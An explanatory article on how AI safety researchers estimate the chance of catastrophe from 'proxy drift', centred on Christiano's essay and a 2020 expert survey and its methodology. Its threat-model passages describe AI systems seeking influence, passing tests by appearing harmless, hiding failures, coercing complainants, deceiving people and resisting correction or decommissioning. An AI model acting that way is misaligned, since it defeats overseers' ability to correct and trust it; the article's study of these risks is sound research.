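# AI safety researchers' probability estimates for catastrophe from proxy drift without power-seeking AI

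## The drift scenario and what it means to give it a probability

AI safety researchers disagree about what a catastrophe would look like. In the drift scenario, AI systems run more and more of society using proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for things people care about. The proxies gradually stop matching what they stand for, and people permanently lose influence over the future, although no AI system set out to take it from them. In the most familiar account, by contrast, one machine far more capable than people turns against them and quickly takes over the world.

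Researchers have rarely estimated the probability of this scenario. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) listed it separately in an August 2020 poll of AI safety and governance researchers. Any such estimate depends on what the scenario includes and on what total respondents took their figure to be a share of.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Police forces exist to keep people safe, but safety is hard to measure, so governments judge them by the number of crimes they record. A force can lower that number by preventing crime or, with less effort, by recording less of it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once people optimise it hard. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975.

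Police crime recording in England and Wales is a well-documented case. In April 2014 a committee of MPs reported strong evidence that the police were under-recording crime, especially sexual crime. UK Parliament's *Why we can’t rely on police recorded crime statistics* (2014) gives numerical targets as one cause, because they rewarded officers for mis-recording. Later that year the police inspectorate checked more than 8,000 reports from the public. According to HMIC's *Victims let down by poor crime-recording*, forces had failed to record 19% of the crimes reported to them, and a third of the violent ones.

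HMIC's inspectors blamed this mainly on weak supervision and poor knowledge of the rules rather than on targets, and found little firm evidence that anyone had pressed officers to manipulate figures. Yet of the 8,600 police staff who said they made recording decisions, 39% said that performance and other pressures distorted those decisions. Goodhart's law probably explains part of the gap, and ordinary carelessness much of the rest.

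The gap was also repairable. In August 2025 the inspectorate's *How effectively do police record crime* put the share of crime that police recorded at 94.8%, up from 80.5% in 2014. Outsiders could go back to the original reports, compare them with the record and demand better. Such repairs can backfire. Gibilisco and Horz (2026), in *Juking the Stats*, built a game-theoretic model of an offender and an enforcer, and showed that giving the enforcer stronger disincentives to manipulate data can increase misreporting. The drift scenario still differs from the police case, because nobody in it can do an audit like the one done in 2014.

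### Christiano's essay, Part 1

The scenario comes from *What failure looks like*, a March 2019 essay by Paul Christiano. The essay tells a two-part story in place of the stock picture of a malicious machine that surprises its makers. Both parts assume that AI is widely used and that nobody has solved intent alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what people want.

Part 1 contrasts persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping him decide whether he *should*. Someone trying to persuade Bob can test many messages and keep whichever works, but this method cannot be used to help him decide, because no quick measurement shows whether the help was any good. Machine learning improves software by trying a great many options and keeping what scores well, so it is suited to persuading Bob and badly suited to helping him. It will therefore widen a gap that already exists, since lowering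 reported crime is easier than preventing crime, and raising reported life satisfaction is easier than helping people live well.

People will want the benefits anyway, and will build proxies to get them. Companies will use profit to measure how well they serve consumers, and law enforcement will try to reduce complaints. This works for a while. Later, companies profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and complaints stay low because automated law enforcement hides its failures and coerces people who would complain. People notice and fix the measures. But as the systems grow more complex, fixing the measures becomes too hard for human reasoning, so people leave that to trial and error too, using another easily measured target. Eventually any large attempt at reform runs into the combined effect of millions of systems pursuing simple goals.

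The drift may never cause alarm. People do get richer for a time, and a country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Thoughtful people can reasonably disagree about whether the goals AI systems in effect serve are worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. In this ending, which Christiano called "going out with a whimper," human values survive as one fairly weak force among many.

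*Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) reduces Part 1 to a chain of steps, and the order of the last steps matters. AI systems first gain influence, and the proxies diverge from what people want only after people can no longer take that influence back. If the proxies failed conspicuously while people still had control, the result would be a scandal and an inquiry, much as in 2014.

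### Part 2, and where the two meet

Part 2 starts from how developers train AI systems, which is by searching through huge numbers of policies, or ways of behaving, and keeping those that score well. Suppose one of these policies happens to aim at expanding its own influence and has a detailed understanding of the world. It will score well on almost any test, because scoring well is how a system gains influence. Its test results will then look the same as those of a system that does what its developers intended.

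Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking policies. One reason to worry is that many different goals could lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But training changes successful policies a little at a time, so a roughly well-behaved system might become established before any system was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. Overall, Christiano judged that influence-seeking would "very plausibly" appear if developers made no special effort to prevent it.

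Influence-seeking behaviour is hard to remove once present, because developers who favour systems that seem harmless are rewarding the appearance of harmlessness. Early on, influence-seeking systems mostly make themselves useful. Eventually society reaches a point where it could not recover if many automated systems failed together, and these systems then stand to gain more from a breakdown than from continued cooperation. The breakdown may start with a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack that sets off a cascade of failures. It may also happen without any visible disaster, with generals one day issuing an order and finding that nothing happens. People can eventually rebuild after ordinary accidents and conflicts, but here they would have to do so alongside capable, influence-seeking systems that they probably could not get rid of.

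The two parts differ in what the systems pursue. In Part 1 they pursue badly chosen measures that people gave them, while in Part 2 they seek influence for its own sake, which nobody asked them to do. In the comments beneath the essay, Christiano gave control of the military as a central example of influence, so armies of robots belong to Part 2. In Part 1 he expected developers to succeed in building systems that avoid killing people, but expected problems with facts too complicated for people to judge.

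The border is still blurred, as Christiano acknowledged. An automated law enforcement system that starts seizing resources to avoid being decommissioned might be following a proxy that has broken down completely, or it might have stopped following the proxy. Part 2 also takes place in a world that already has the problems of Part 1. When Carl Shulman pressed him on this in a comment, Christiano agreed that a robot takeover would come soon after things went badly wrong, perhaps about a year later. He also said that the closing image of Part 1, in which people spread through the stars with their values diluted, was misleading. A researcher who gives a probability for "Part 1" could therefore mean a phase that ends in takeover or a world that never has one, and only the second is a case of drift alone.

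The speed of a catastrophe does not show whether drift or influence-seeking AI caused it. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, an abrupt event such as an overt takeover, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions build up until they cross critical thresholds. Influence-seeking systems can also win control slowly and quietly, even legally, so a high probability of gradual catastrophe does not imply a high probability of drift.

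### Catastrophe without extinction

Everybody might survive the drift scenario, so whether it counts as an existential catastrophe depends on the definition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced one in 2002. His later version, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), defines an existential risk as one that could prematurely wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth, or permanently and drastically destroy its chances of a good future. An existential catastrophe occurs when such a risk comes true. The Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* page gives permanent global totalitarianism as an example that doesn't involve extinction.

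Bostrom divides existential risks into four classes: extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realization, and ruin after humanity has reached technological maturity in good order. Drift fits best in "flawed realization", in which humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". *Irremediably* means that nobody can feasibly correct the flaw later, and *dismally* means that the outcome allows only a small part of the value that humanity could otherwise have achieved.

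Take permanence first. Part 1 does not have AI systems directly causing extinction, and Clarke concluded that it can be an existential catastrophe in itself only if a worse world becomes locked in, meaning impossible to reverse. Fifty years of manipulative companies and false crime figures, followed by successful reform, would be a misfortune on a large scale and no existential catastrophe. Researchers who think reform would come in time can accept most of Part 1 as a forecast and still give the drift scenario a very low probability. (Drift might also make some other catastrophe more likely without being one itself, as Clarke noted, and an estimate for drift as the cause need not include that.)

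It is even less clear how bad the locked-in world would be. Clarke listed possibilities ranging from slow human extinction to a future much better than the present. He guessed that Christiano had in mind a world between these extremes, better than today's, where people keep some influence but can use only 1% of the resources that humanity could eventually have reached in space. Bostrom's definition would count that as a catastrophe because it compares the outcome with what might have been, though many people would find "catastrophe" a strange word for a world more comfortable than their own. Bostrom accepts that the concept is partly evaluative, and Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, writes that it is not completely clear what the notion amounts to. Two researchers could agree on every event of the next thousand years and still give the drift scenario different probabilities,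 because they disagree about whether the result is bad enough to count as a catastrophe.

### Credences and shares

No AI system has yet caused an existential catastrophe, so nobody can estimate the chance of one from past frequencies. The probabilities that researchers give are credences, or degrees of belief. Bostrom uses probability to mean the credence that an ideally reasonable observer would hold given the evidence now available. In this sense, an empty cave is unsafe for anyone who cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in it. Surveys instead collect the credences that actual researchers report.

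A credence in drift can take two forms, and confusing them leads to large errors. An overall probability is the chance that a drift catastrophe happens at all. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another: here, the chance that drift was the cause, supposing that AI has caused an existential catastrophe. Multiplication connects them:

P(drift catastrophe) = P(AI catastrophe) × P(drift, given AI catastrophe)

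Suppose a researcher puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 20% and attributes 10% of that risk to drift. The overall probability of a drift catastrophe is then 0.20 × 0.10, or 2%. A more optimistic colleague puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% and attributes half of that risk to drift, which gives an overall probability of 1%. The colleague's share for drift is five times as large, but the overall probability is half as large.

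Drift's share of the total can also change when nobody has changed their mind about drift. The 20% in the example consists of 2 percentage points for drift and 18 for everything else. If a new safety technique cut the 18 to 9, the total would fall to 11% and drift's share would rise from 10% to about 18%, even though the probability of catastrophe from drift would still be 2%.

Surveys summarize many such answers. Suppose five researchers give drift shares of 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 73%. The median, or middle answer, is 10%. The mean, which is the sum divided by the number of answers, is 22%, well above the median because one answer is very high. The interquartile range covers the middle half of the answers, here from 5% to 20%, or 15 percentage points. When each person divides 100% among several scenarios, the means add up to 100%, but the medians may not.

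The estimates also depend on who was asked. The 2020 survey drew on people who work on AI safety or governance, a small community whose members are more likely than most to have met the distinction between Part 1 and Part 2. Many of them presumably chose the work because they already thought the danger serious, which would push their overall probabilities up. AI researchers at large are a far bigger group, and most of them work on making systems perform better. AI Impacts, an organisation that surveys them, reports that the median machine learning researcher appeared to put a 5–10% chance on extinction from human-level AI. Multiplying that figure by the share that safety researchers give to drift would combine the beliefs of two different groups. It would also apply a share of existential catastrophe to a figure for extinction, which most versions of drift do not involve.

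## The 2020 survey that gave the drift scenario its own line

By 2020, researchers who worried about AI no longer agreed on how it might cause a catastrophe. Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had described the original scenario, in which a single machine escapes human control. Critics had since attacked it, and other researchers had proposed alternatives, mostly in blog posts. Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett wanted to know which scenarios their colleagues found likely, partly so that researchers could decide which ones to study more closely. They ran their survey in August 2020, seventeen months after Christiano's essay appeared, and published a short report, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, in June 2021.

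### Who answered

The team invited 135 people and 75 replied, a response rate of 56%. Many of those invited worked at university centres, including the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown, and Mila, a machine learning institute in Montreal. Others worked at AI Impacts, the Center on Long-Term Risk, the Future of Life Institute, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Partnership on AI and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The team also invited some independent researchers.

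The team sought people who had taken the time to form their own views about existential risk from AI, a narrower group than people who work on AI safety. OpenAI and DeepMind, two of the companies building the most advanced systems at the time, were not on the list. Only one of the 43 respondents who named an employer worked at MIRI, whose researchers tend to give very high probabilities of catastrophe. Nobody knows how the 60 people who did not reply would have answered.

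Before the launch, the team tested the questions in about ten calls, in which a tester filled in the survey while thinking aloud. *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk*, a later account of the project, recommends this method over asking for comments by email. The drawback was that the most useful testers were people the team would have wanted as respondents, and the field was so small that there were few to spare.

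### The questions

For the central question, respondents assumed that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred and estimated the probability of each of five scenarios, with a sixth option for anything else. "Existential catastrophe" followed Bostrom's definition, which does not require extinction. A catastrophe counted as "due to AI" if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently.

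In short paraphrase, the five scenarios were these:

- **Single superintelligence.** One AI system that is hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to dominate the world, and the future then contains very little that people value.
- **Influence-seeking.** Developers accidentally train several AI systems to seek influence. Once these are capable enough they fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future.
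- **Drift.** AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the goals people care about, and people permanently lose some influence over the future.
- **War.** Humans fight a war that developments in AI have made worse, and their deliberate use of weapons causes a catastrophe that would not have happened without AI.
- **Misuse.** One or more people or groups cause the catastrophe by intentionally misusing AI, outside a war of that kind.

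The survey labelled the first scenario "Superintelligence", after Bostrom's 2014 book. The team later thought the label was probably a mistake, because the book describes many scenarios and this is only the one that most readers remember.

The drift option excluded cases in which the single-superintelligence or influence-seeking scenario also occurred. A respondent who thought that drift would weaken society and that influence-seeking systems would then cause the catastrophe should therefore have counted that outcome under influence-seeking. If respondents applied this exclusion, the survey is unusually valuable as evidence about drift alone.

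The team also asked people not to estimate the probability of any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. This minimum was meant to keep out pure guesses, though it is low for a question about the permanent fate of humanity.

### The answers

The averages came out close together.

| Scenario | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Single superintelligence | 10–12.5% | 16% |
| Influence-seeking | 10–12.5% | 16% |
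| Drift | 10–12.5% | 18% |
| War | 10–12.5% | 15–18% |
| Misuse | 10–12.5% | 15–18% |
| Other | 20% | 25% |

All of these are conditional probabilities, or shares of the risk from AI. The short report gives only ranges for the five named scenarios. It puts the drift scenario's median between 10% and 12.5% but doesn't give the exact figure.

The three exact means come from a preprint of the full paper. *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) compared seven accounts of how AI systems might take control of the future, and a comment posted with the article listed the means for the three that the survey had covered. Drift had the highest of the three, at 18%, and no other named scenario had a higher mean.

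Drift did surprisingly well for a scenario without power-seeking AI, but its lead was only two percentage points. Across 75 respondents, that is 150 points in total, which two or three people with very high estimates for drift could have supplied. The evidence supports the claim that these researchers took drift about as seriously as the two better-known scenarios, but not that they considered it the most likely.

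The means also total at least 105% instead of 100%, and rounding cannot explain all of the excess. Some respondents may have skipped scenarios they felt unable to judge, so that each mean covers only those who answered, or some may have given answers that totalled more than 100%. Scaling the means down to total 100% would lower the figure for drift from 18% to about 17%.

Respondents assigned the largest share of the risk to "other". Some described the scenarios they had in mind, most of which had no public write-up. The team took this as a reason to look for dangers that nobody had yet worked out in detail. It is also a reason for caution about the named scenarios, since researchers who had thought about the subject for years put a fifth or a quarter of the risk outside the five most discussed in the field.

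### Similar averages, different opinions

Hardly any respondent found the scenarios about equally likely, though the table might suggest otherwise. Someone with no preference would have given each of the six options about 17%, but 96% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least one scenario, 89% did so for at least two, and 64% for at least three. About half gave 5% or less to two or more. Every scenario also had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, so at least one researcher thought that if AI ruins the future, drift will very probably be how it happens.

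One of the short report's two measures of this disagreement is the mean absolute deviation, the average distance between people's answers and the mean. It was 13 percentage points for the single-superintelligence scenario and ranged from 9 to 18 across all six options. The team calculated that if respondents split into six equal camps, each completely certain of a different option, the deviation would be about 28 points, more than twice the figure for the single-superintelligence scenario.

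The other measure, the interquartile range, was 5% to 20% for the single-superintelligence scenario. The short report does not give the range for the drift scenario, but the ranges for all the options were between 15 and 31 percentage points wide. Since nobody can answer below 0%, a range at least 15 points wide must reach 15% or higher. So roughly a quarter or more of respondents gave drift at least 15% of the risk, while at least half gave it 12.5% or less.

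Respondents did not fall into obvious camps. When Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked whether answers to different scenarios went together, Clarke posted the correlations beneath the report and described them as weak. Respondents showed no strong tendency to rate drift and influence-seeking both high or both low, even though the two scenarios are halves of the same Christiano essay.

Some negative correlation was expected, because giving a larger share to one scenario leaves less for the others. If six shares always total 100% and vary equally, the correlations between pairs must average −0.2. Weak correlations are therefore roughly what people with unrelated opinions about each scenario would produce. Clarke added that the correlations might have been stronger if the survey had not asked people to skip scenarios they had barely considered.

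Respondents also had little confidence in their own figures. The team asked them how certain they were on a scale from 0, meaning they had picked their answers at random, to 6, meaning they were as certain as they would be about the odds of a fair die. The median answer was 2. A researcher who wrote 10% for drift in August might well have written 5% or 20% in September, so part of the measured disagreement probably comes from variation in each person's answers over time rather than from settled differences of view.

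*Lessons learned* gives another reason for caution. The team did not preregister its analysis, meaning that it did not commit in advance to particular hypotheses and tests, and it went through two rounds of studying the results and writing up conclusions. This matters for broad claims drawn from the data, but much less for the drift figures, which only summarize what people answered.

In March 2023 Maxime Riche used the survey's shares to compare fields of research, and found that work on partial or naive alignment came out as important as work on the hard version of the problem. Clarke replied that the survey did not support this kind of inference because respondents were very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and no scenario belonged to a single field. Better cooperation, for example, might reduce the danger of both war and misaligned AI. Schuett had earlier told another reader that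 the results were only "signposts" to the scenarios people found most plausible. Riche answered that uncertainty was a poor reason to discard the estimates when nobody had better ones, and asked whether they at least placed the fields within a factor of ten of one another. The survey is good evidence that safety researchers do not regard drift as negligible, since they gave it a median of 10% or more, but it does little to show whether drift deserves more attention than influence-seeking, because the differences between the estimates are far smaller than the uncertainty in them.

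### Half the risk for three scenarios

One figure in the short report looks like a mistake. The median respondent's total for the three scenarios involving misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals people do not want) was 50%. Those scenarios are single-superintelligence, influence-seeking and drift. Each had a median of 10% to 12.5%, so the three medians add up to only 30% to 37.5%.

Both figures can be right, because medians do not add up the way means do. Suppose three researchers give these answers:

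| | Single superintelligence | Influence-seeking | Drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 30% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Second researcher | 10% | 30% | 10% | 50% |
| Third researcher | 10% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% | 50% |

Every researcher gave the three scenarios a total of 50%, but the medians add up to only 30%. Each researcher rated a different scenario most likely, so each scenario has one high estimate that the median does not reflect. The mean includes that estimate. In this example, the mean for each scenario is about 17%, and the three means add up to the full 50%.

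The mean for drift was 18%, and the means for the two scenarios in which AI systems are hostile or seek influence were 16% each. These add up to 50%, close to the 49% that Clarke and Martin give as the mean of respondents' totals. Judged by the means, these researchers considered a takeover by hostile or influence-seeking systems, at 32% combined, almost twice as likely a cause of catastrophe as drift alone.

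Sixty-nine percent of respondents reported that they had lowered their estimate for the single-superintelligence scenario, the oldest of the scenarios, since their first year in the field. The team warned that this did not necessarily mean they now thought AI was less likely to become so powerful suddenly. Some respondents may have thought that as plausible as ever but come to expect a different catastrophe first.

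The same point applies to drift and probably lowers its estimated probability, because drift is slow and only one catastrophe can be the first to destroy humanity's prospects. A researcher could expect society to be relying heavily on false measures by the middle of the century and still give the drift scenario a small share, if they thought a war or a takeover would probably come before the loss of influence became permanent.

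### The unpublished full version

The short report left out the survey's other main question, which asked for the overall probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI. People with access to the longer paper made the answers known, and the blogger Scott Alexander described them in the summer of 2021 in Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*. The median estimate was about 10% overall, about 5% for the next 50 years alone, and about 25% if nobody made a directed effort to prevent catastrophe. The survey team gave the corresponding means as 23%, 12% and 32%. Individual answers to the overall question ranged from 0.1% to 100%.

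Alexander concluded from this that even people who work on aligning AI mostly give a low probability, about 10%, to human extinction from unaligned AI. But the survey question also covered wars, deliberate misuse, and permanent losses that leave everyone alive, as the drift scenario may. If half of the risk comes from the three misalignment scenarios, the figure for misaligned AI is closer to 5%, and the figure for extinction is lower still.

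Alexander also reported that respondents worried slightly more about the dangers closest to their own work. People in government and policy worried more about war and misuse, while people in technical fields worried more about failures to solve hard optimisation problems. Alexander estimated the difference at roughly 10% versus 15%, based on graphs that were hard to read. A survey of technical researchers alone might therefore have given drift a somewhat larger share, and a survey of policy researchers a smaller one. The reason for the difference is unclear. Researchers may understand the dangers in their own field better, or they may have entered the field because they already feared those dangers.

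Astral Codex Ten was most surprised that war and misuse were not rated the most likely scenarios. Both seem more ordinary than a sudden superintelligence, and both could happen before any of the stranger scenarios had time to develop. One possible explanation is that people have recovered from terrible wars, while the survey counted a catastrophe only if it ended humanity or permanently ruined its potential. Irreversible drift meets that standard more easily because permanence is part of the scenario's definition.

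Clarke and Martin used the preprint to estimate how much of the risk their article covered. The three scenarios that appear in both the article and the survey accounted for about 50% of the risk, war and misuse together for 26%, and "other" for 25%. (The short report's separate means for war and misuse imply a higher figure than 26%, perhaps again because of skipped questions.) At least a few respondents had used "other" for variations on the three misalignment scenarios, and the article also discussed some of these variations. The article therefore covered between 50% and 75% of the risk, probably closer to 50%.

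Clarke and Martin defined an AI takeover as any future in which AI systems with undesirable goals make the most consequential decisions, a definition that includes drift. Their 50% to 75% range therefore includes the 18% for drift and covers more than power-seeking AI. The 18% may also be slightly too low, since some of the variations filed under "other" could have been versions of drift.

The full paper, *Existential Risks from AI: A Survey of Expert Opinion*, appears never to have been published. In June 2021 the team said only that it might publish the full results later, and offered access on request. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023), a list of polls on the subject, still relied on the short report and described the survey as ranking scenarios, not estimating the probability of the risks. That accurately describes what the team published, but not everything it asked. Outsiders cannot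 calculate the missing results themselves, because the team promised respondents that only its three members would see the raw answers.

### From a share to an overall probability

Multiplying the overall risk by drift's share of it gives a rough probability of a drift catastrophe. With medians for both, 10% times 10–12.5% gives 1% to 1.25%. With the median overall risk and the range of mean shares for the named scenarios, 10% times 15–18% gives 1.5% to 1.8%, and drift's own mean is at the top of that range. With means for both, 23% times 18% gives about 4%, so the choice of average alone changes the estimate by a factor of four.

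None of these products is a result of the survey. The proper method would be to multiply each respondent's overall probability by the same respondent's drift share, and only then take the median or mean. This needs the raw answers, because the outcome depends on which overall probability goes with which share. Suppose three researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, 10% and 60%, and suppose that their drift shares, in some order, are 2%, 10% and 40%. Here are two ways of matching them:

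| Chance of AI catastrophe | Drift share, first case | Drift catastrophe, first case | Drift share, second case | Drift catastrophe, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 0.5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 2% | 0.2% | 40% | 4% |
| 60% | 40% | 24% | 2% | 1.2% |
| **Median** | | **0.5%** | | **1.2%** |
| **Mean** | | **8.2%** | | **1.9%** |

In both cases, the original answers each have a median of 10%, and multiplying the medians gives 1%. The true median is half of that in the first case and slightly more in the second. Multiplying the means gives 4.3%, which is further off, since the true means are 8.2% in the first case and 1.9% in the second.

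The survey's published results don't show which case is closer to the truth. If the most pessimistic respondents mainly feared a hostile or influence-seeking AI, as seems likely, the second case is the better model and the 4% figure is too high. But a few unusual respondents could reverse this. One person who was certain of catastrophe and blamed drift for 70% of it would add almost a percentage point to the mean of 75 people but barely change the median. The median-based figure of about 1% is therefore the safer description of a typical respondent, and it applies to all future time. Respondents gave no separate scenario shares for a catastrophe within 50 years, so the survey provides no basis for multiplying the 5% estimate for that period by drift's share.

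## How the 2020 survey's wording and format shaped the answers

The drift scenario's 18% is the average of answers to a single sentence in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. The sentence describes people permanently losing "some influence over the future" and ends with a bracketed note excluding cases where the single-superintelligence or influence-seeking scenario also occurs. The survey presented it as one of six options, defined catastrophe broadly, and let respondents skip it. Any of these choices could have affected the estimate, and not all in the same direction.

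### What the drift option covered

Because of the bracket, respondents had to estimate how likely drift was to ruin the future without AI systems also seizing control in one of the two listed ways. Suppose a researcher thinks that false measures will badly misdirect society in 60% of the futures that end in an AI catastrophe, but expects influence-seeking systems to take over in five-sixths of that 60%. The researcher should answer 10%, but would answer 60% if they overlooked the bracket.

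The bracket therefore greatly lowers the estimate of anyone who, like Christiano, expects a takeover to follow soon after drift. It may also explain some of the highest answers. At least one respondent gave drift 70% or more, and may have been certain that society would drift while allowing that something worse might follow.

The two takeover scenarios had no such bracket, so a case involving both drift and takeover counted only as takeover. This is the right rule for measuring drift alone, but the resulting means of 18% for drift and 16% for influence-seeking don't show how the harm from proxies compares with the harm from influence-seeking.

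The drift option also excludes only two kinds of takeover, not all power-seeking. The single-superintelligence scenario requires one hostile system that rises quickly. The influence-seeking scenario requires several systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, whose failure leaves people extinct or with no influence at all. Plenty of power-seeking fits neither description. For example, an automated police force with the goal of keeping complaints low might block every attempt to change that goal, because a change would lower its score. It would be seeking power to serve its proxy, and the drift option does not exclude that.

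Informed readers did imagine drift this way. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander paraphrased the option using the example of a robot police officer programmed to cut the crime rate. The robot makes crimes hard to report and then deceives everyone involved to keep them from closing the loophole, so it is already working against the people who might correct it.

Read literally, the survey's descriptions would sort some possible futures like this:

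| What happens | Do AI systems seek power? | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Systems follow bad proxies, and people slowly lose the ability to correct them | No | Drift |
| Systems following bad proxies resist correction to protect their scores, and people lose some influence | Yes, as a means | Drift |
| One system with a bad proxy gradually gains control of the world | Yes, as a means | Drift or "other" |
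| Society drifts, then influence-seeking systems fail together and people lose all influence | Yes | Influence-seeking |
| Influence-seeking systems take most of the control, but people keep a little | Yes | Probably "other" |

Only the top row covers drift without power-seeking AI. A researcher who answered 18% might have meant 10% for that row and 8% for the next, and readers can't separate the two using the published results. In this respect, the survey's figure overestimates the risk from drift without power-seeking.

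The survey team seems to have thought of drift as a kind of takeover. Its report grouped drift with the two other AI scenarios as concerns about powerful, misaligned systems that "take control of the future". The report came out ten months after the survey, so it can't have influenced the answers. But the respondents came from the same small field as the team, and many had probably read the same essays and interpreted them the same way.

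The words "some influence" are harder to judge. The influence-seeking scenario required extinction or the loss of *all* influence, whereas the drift scenario required people to lose only some. A world in which people keep 90% of their influence meets the drift condition, as does one in which they keep 1%. On its own, this weaker condition should raise the estimate for drift.

However, respondents were supposed to assume an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic loss of humanity's potential. Someone who kept this in mind may have taken "some" as a sign that the scenario was too mild to qualify, and given a low probability. Researchers disagree about how large a loss must be to qualify. In a 2021 discussion of a different survey, Rob Bensinger called the loss of 10% of all reachable galaxies a clear existential catastrophe, while another participant could imagine people who care about the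 long-term future regarding 90% of the possible value as basically a win. Even if such people shared Bensinger's beliefs about what AI will do, they would have counted far fewer cases of lost influence under drift as existential catastrophes than he would.

### Catastrophes that AI could have prevented

The survey also defined a catastrophe "due to AI" broadly. Its instructions gave three kinds of example: AI causes the catastrophe directly, AI is a risk factor without which the catastrophe would not have happened, or humanity survives but uses AI so poorly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. Catastrophes from proxy drift fit naturally into the third kind.

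One reader pointed out that the survey's definition of a catastrophe due to AI also covers some in which AI played no part. Suppose that by 2050 nobody has developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and a nuclear war then ruins humanity's future. If a well-aligned AGI would have prevented this, humanity could have avoided the catastrophe by developing AI differently, so it was due to AI under the survey's definition.

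The team replied that it had meant to include such cases, but agreed that respondents might not have understood this and that the instructions should have made it clear. Daniel Filan, who had taken the survey, remembered being unsure whether to count them. Another reader objected that the question combined the dangers of using too much AI and too little, which call for opposite responses. The team replied that different decisions about AI would have prevented the catastrophe in both cases, and that the survey was about what might go wrong, not how to respond.

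Schuett conceded more, calling the criticism justified in a reply, but guessed that the problem had not occurred to most respondents and had probably not distorted the results meaningfully. Schuett added that this was hard to know, and that Filan's comment suggested the problem had had some effect.

The broad reading lowers drift's share of the total risk but doesn't change drift's own probability, provided that the researcher uses the same definition for both questions. If a researcher sees a 10% chance of a catastrophe that AI helps to cause, including 1 percentage point for drift, drift's share is 10%. If the same researcher also counts a 5% chance of catastrophes that AI could have prevented, the total rises to 15% and drift's share falls to just under 7%. Multiplying the total by the share gives 1% in both cases. A researcher who used the broad reading for the total, but considered only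 catastrophes that AI helps to cause when dividing it up, would end up at 1.5% for drift.

### The pull of an equal split

Respondents also saw the scenarios as a list, and lists influence probability estimates. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that when an analyst divides the possibilities into a set of events and asks for the probability of each, people's estimates lean towards an equal split across whichever events the analyst lists. They called this effect partition dependence. They proposed that people start by giving every event the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know.

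For example, when people are asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week, they tend to think of two possibilities, Sunday or not Sunday, which pulls their estimates towards one half. When the same question is worded as the probability that the hottest day of the week will be Sunday, they tend to think of seven days, which pulls their estimates towards one seventh.

The effect is fairly robust. Fox and Clemen observed it in five studies, for both separate events and continuous quantities. It weakened as people knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis, who obtain such estimates from other people for a living, were also susceptible. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a preregistered replication of related experiments that Fox and Rottenstreich published in 2003, mostly succeeded, but it found weaker effects than the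 original and no consistent support for one of the four studies or for one item in another.

An equal split among six options gives each 16.7%. The five named scenarios in the AI survey had means of 15% to 18%. Partition dependence would produce this pattern, and the respondents were probably prone to it because they knew the subject but had little confidence in their answers.

The 75 respondents did not all split their probability equally among the options. If they had, the average distance from the mean would have been zero for every option. It was between 9 and 18 points, compared with about 28 for complete polarisation. The means were close together largely because respondents favoured different options.

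A partial pull could still have affected them. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, a later paper on how to reduce partition dependence, models a judged probability as a weighted combination of the real support for an event and a prior belief. If the prior belief is an equal split over six options, the model becomes:

answer = *w* × 16.7% + (1 − *w*) × belief

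Here *w* is the weight a person gives to the equal split. When *w* is one half, a researcher whose considered belief in drift is 4% will answer about 10%, close to the survey's median. The same researcher would answer about 6% if the list had twelve options, and 27% if the only options were "drift" and "something else". A strong pull toward the equal split could therefore make a scenario that researchers consider nearly negligible look serious.

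The published answers limit how strong the pull toward 16.7% can have been. In this model, nobody can answer below *w* × 16.7%, even for a scenario they consider impossible. Yet 77% of respondents gave 5% or less to at least one scenario, so their *w* can be at most 30%. If everyone had a *w* of 30%, a median answer of 10% to 12.5% for drift would correspond to a median belief of about 7% to 11%. The mean belief would be just under 19%, slightly above the mean answer of 18%, because the pull also lowers high answers.

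The model assumes that each person applies the same weight to every scenario, which may be wrong. A respondent might firmly reject the single-superintelligence scenario, give it 2%, and spread the remaining 98% evenly over five scenarios they had no real view on, which would put drift at almost 20% by default. Only the individual answers could show how often this happened. A better test would have given random halves of the sample different lists, for example with drift split into corporate and governmental versions on one list, to see whether drift's combined total rose. With 75 respondents, though, this test could have detected only a large effect.

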